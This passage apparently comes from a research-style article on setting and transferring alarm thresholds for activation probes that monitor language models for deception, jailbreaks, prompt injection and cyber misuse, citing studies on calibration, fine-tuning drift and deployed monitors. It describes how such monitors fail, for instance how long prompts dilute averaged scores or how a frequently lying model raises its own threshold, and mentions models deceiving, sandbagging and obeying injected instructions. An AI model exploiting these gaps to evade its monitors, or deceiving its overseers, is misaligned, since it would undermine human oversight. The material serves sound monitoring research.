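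This procedure assumes exchangeability, meaning that calibration examples and future harmless examples are statistically interchangeable. Under that assumption, if researchers set the threshold at the highest of m calibration scores, a new harmless example exceeds it with probability 1/(m + 1), because each of the m + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. Nineteen calibration examples are therefore enough for a false positive rate of 5% on average.

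A particular set of 19 examples could still be unlucky and contain no high scores. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the number needed for a guarantee. Let α be the allowed false positive rate, and let q be the score that exactly a share α of harmless examples exceed. With the threshold at the highest calibration score, the true rate is above α only if all m examples scored below q. If the examples are independent, the probability of this is (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95% confidence, it must be no more than 0.05, so

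m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

| Allowed false positive rate | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

With only 19 examples, there is a 38% chance that the true rate is above 5%. As Gao points out, the guarantee also requires the examples to be independent, not just exchangeable, so ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten examples.

These are minimums, and using so few examples reduces detection somewhat. A threshold at the highest of 59 scores gives an average false positive rate of 1/60, or 1.7%, which is stricter than necessary. In model A above, that threshold would typically be about 2.3 and catch about 76% of deceptive responses. With more examples, researchers can set the threshold at a lower score and keep the same guarantee. Gao had 100 harmless cases in one experiment and could use the second-highest score for a 5% rate and the fifth-highest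 for 10%.

Researchers also need to decide whether one example is a single step or a whole task. If a monitor checks an agent after every step with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and false alarms are independent, the probability of at least one in n steps is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 23% for five steps and 64% for 20. If Gemma takes five steps on a task and Llama takes 20, their false alarm rates per task will differ by that much even if their thresholds give the same rate per step.

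### The wrong harmless examples

A threshold's false-alarm rate can depend more on the harmless examples used to set it than on the change of model. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, then tested it on safe requests that sound dangerous. Mean-difference probes rotated from another model flagged 31% of these requests. Probes trained on the target model flagged 27%, so 22 of the 26 percentage points above the intended 5% appeared without any transfer between models.

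Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found the same problem in four models with detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They first set 5% thresholds using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and measured false alarms on harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat dataset. They then set new thresholds using other ToxicChat prompts. These are the results for a linear probe trained separately on each model, with the share of attacks averaged over 12 kinds of jailbreak:

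| Model | False alarms, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The new thresholds cut the false alarm rate to roughly 3 to 5%, but the probes then caught far fewer attacks. Much of their apparent success had come from flagging too many prompts, both attacks and harmless ones.

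Using the same calibration prompts for every model also didn't give the models equal false positive rates. Mistral and Vicuna looked equally easy to monitor with the Dolly thresholds, but with the ToxicChat thresholds, the share of attacks the probe caught was 10 percentage points higher on Mistral than on Vicuna.

These false alarm rates are too high to be explained by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that a threshold set for 5% false alarms on 200 calibration prompts could plausibly give up to about 9%, and all four models exceeded that. Another detector in the study, which compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, had false alarm rates of 11.6 to 27.2%. Calibrating that detector on ToxicChat gave a lower false alarm rate than calibrating it on Dolly, even with the same number of prompts, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number.

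One successful check on new data is weak evidence that a threshold transfers, because the failures can be concentrated in a few subject areas. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a compliance probe's thresholds across 20 subject areas within a 1-billion-parameter model. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate in one area had a median rate of 7% in the others, but the rate reached 26 to 31% at the 95th percentile. The probe still ranked examples well in every pair of areas, with AUROCs of at least 0.79.

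A statistical guarantee on the false alarm rate doesn't help if the new data differ from the calibration data. Gao used a probe on a Qwen2.5-7B agent to predict whether the agent would obey malicious instructions planted in its tool results. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if the probe flagged any of its safe attempts. The threshold was set to keep the false alarm rate below 10% with 95% confidence, but when the same model was tested on different tasks, 14 of 75 cases (18.67%) were false alarms. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of seeing 14 or more would have been about 0.2%.

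In a second experiment, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% rate. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.874.

A deception probe is run on responses the model wrote, so changing the model also changes the data. Gemma's honest answers may differ from Llama's in length, caution and style. Researchers therefore need honest answers from Gemma to set its threshold, even if the users and their questions stay the same.

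### Losses at the right false positive rate

Alpman and Altun solved most of the problem with good calibration. They repeatedly split 250 safe requests that sound dangerous in half, set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate on one half, and checked it on the other. With the false positive rate near 5%, rotated mean-difference probes caught 81.1% of dangerous requests, compared with 86.0% for the target models' own probes. Rotated logistic probes, tuned for accuracy on the source model, caught only 50.7%. The choice of probe therefore mattered much more than the remaining loss from moving a mean-difference probe.

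Bakker and Louizos found larger losses when they used anchors to move probes for unsafe replies between models. At a 10% false positive rate, the share of unsafe replies caught fell from 82.0% to 63.5% on the BeaverTails dataset and from 65.9% to 53.0% on Toxic-chat. The 63.5% figure has a standard error of 10.5 percentage points. These figures are already calculated at the threshold that gives exactly 10% false positives on the target model, so recalibration wouldn't recover the loss.

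The loss looked smaller when measured by AUROC, which fell only from 0.875 to 0.836 on Toxic-chat. AUROC averages over every false positive rate, while a monitor uses only one, usually a low one. If every attack scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the top 5%, the AUROC is at least 0.92, but a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate catches none of the attacks.

In Tehabsim and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3, the detector that uses reference prompts had an AUROC of 0.918 for one kind of jailbreak but caught only 0.2% of those attacks at a 5% threshold. On Mistral, it caught all of them. On Llama-2, it caught 11% at a false positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. In such cases, a small error in the threshold can determine whether a monitor appears to work.

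For the same reason, the probe with the highest AUROC may not be the best to use. In an exploratory test, Gao optimized a refusal-predicting probe for false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% false positive rate, it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms.

### Thresholds after fine-tuning

A monitor can also go out of date when its own model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of linear probe on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three were meant to detect harmful prompts, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and the fourth to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models without changing the probes.

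Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, caused a drop that large in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning an already quantized model did so in 54%. Probes for personal information were affected most.

The losses were larger at low false positive rates. Across all the updates, the high-stakes probes' AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of high-stakes prompts they detected at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points. This comparison holds the false positive rate at 1% before and after the update, so it leaves out any further harm from keeping the old threshold.

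Duan repaired the probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and updated models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. A case counted as repaired if the probe regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. All 111 cases that needed repair met this criterion, and none required recalibrating the scores, but meeting it doesn't show that the old thresholds still worked.

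The study covers two models and doesn't include deception probes. Still, if light fine-tuning of one model can disrupt a monitor this often, we have little reason to trust a threshold carried to a different family. Nobody seems to have tested whether a deception threshold set on one family works unchanged on another.

### Deployed monitors

Developers who use probes in products set the threshold for the model they monitor, and not all of them start from a fixed false positive rate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Lowering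 the threshold is therefore worthwhile only if it catches more than ten extra percentage points of attacks for each extra point of false alarms on ordinary requests.

The thresholds were deliberately tested on different kinds of data from those used to choose them, and the results depended heavily on prompt length. One probe, which added up the highest token scores from 20 learned components, flagged 1.1% of short ordinary requests but 82% of very long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A long prompt contains many more tokens that could receive a high score.

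A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, where the many harmless tokens pulled the average down. Many deception probes also average over tokens. If one model family writes longer replies than another, a short lie could raise the average score less in that family, and a threshold suited to the shorter replies would miss the lie.

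Kramár and colleagues also tried two thresholds. The system accepts requests that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model for review. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI calibrated a probe for the company's Beam model to flag at most 5% of harmless agent sessions. The probe scores every token, so they applied the limit to whole sessions to keep false alarms from accumulating over a long task. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%.

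Both teams had many examples of attacks, so they could measure what their monitors missed. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on more than a million labeled passages. Nothing comparable exists for deception, where researchers have to verify the lies separately for each model.

### What recalibration cannot do

Setting the threshold on harmless examples controls the false positive rate but doesn't measure how much deception the monitor misses. A probe that scores responses at random can meet a 5% false positive target while catching only about 5% of lies.

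A probe that ranks responses backwards, as the role-play probes did on sandbagging, does even worse. If researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on honest responses, it will flag 5% of honest responses and probably an even smaller share of deceptive ones, but it would still pass the check on held-out harmless data.

The calibration examples may not all be harmless, either. Researchers can usually recognize an ordinary request, but they can't assume that everything a new model writes is honest. Suppose that 10% of the "honest" responses used to calibrate model A are lies. The 95th-percentile threshold then rises from 1.645 to about 3, and the monitor catches about 49% of lies instead of 91%. If a model often deceives, calibrating on its own responses could therefore set the threshold too high to catch much of its deception.

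A new threshold cannot fully separate harmful from harmless prompts when their scores overlap. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five probes that detect harmful requests, all with AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad set of prompts. On 70 closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, and their original thresholds flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless prompts. New thresholds chosen using labeled matched pairs still had error rates of 23 to 33%.

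Finally, equal false positive rates don't make the number of alarms a measure of how often each model deceives. If a model lies in a share s of its responses, and a monitor catches a share r of the lies and wrongly flags a share f of the honest responses, then

share flagged = r × s + f × (1 − s)

Take two models with f = 0.05, and suppose each writes 1,000 responses.

| Model | Lies told | Share of lies caught | Lies flagged | Honest responses flagged | Total alarms |
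|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 50 | 90% | 45 | 47.5 | 92.5 |
| G | 150 | 30% | 45 | 42.5 | 87.5 |

Model G lies three times as often as model F but sets off fewer alarms. Researchers who know r, the share of each model's lies that the probe flags, can solve the equation for s and recover the true lying rates of 5% for F and 15% for G. But to measure r, they need a sample of verified lies from each model that is typical of how that model deceives in use.
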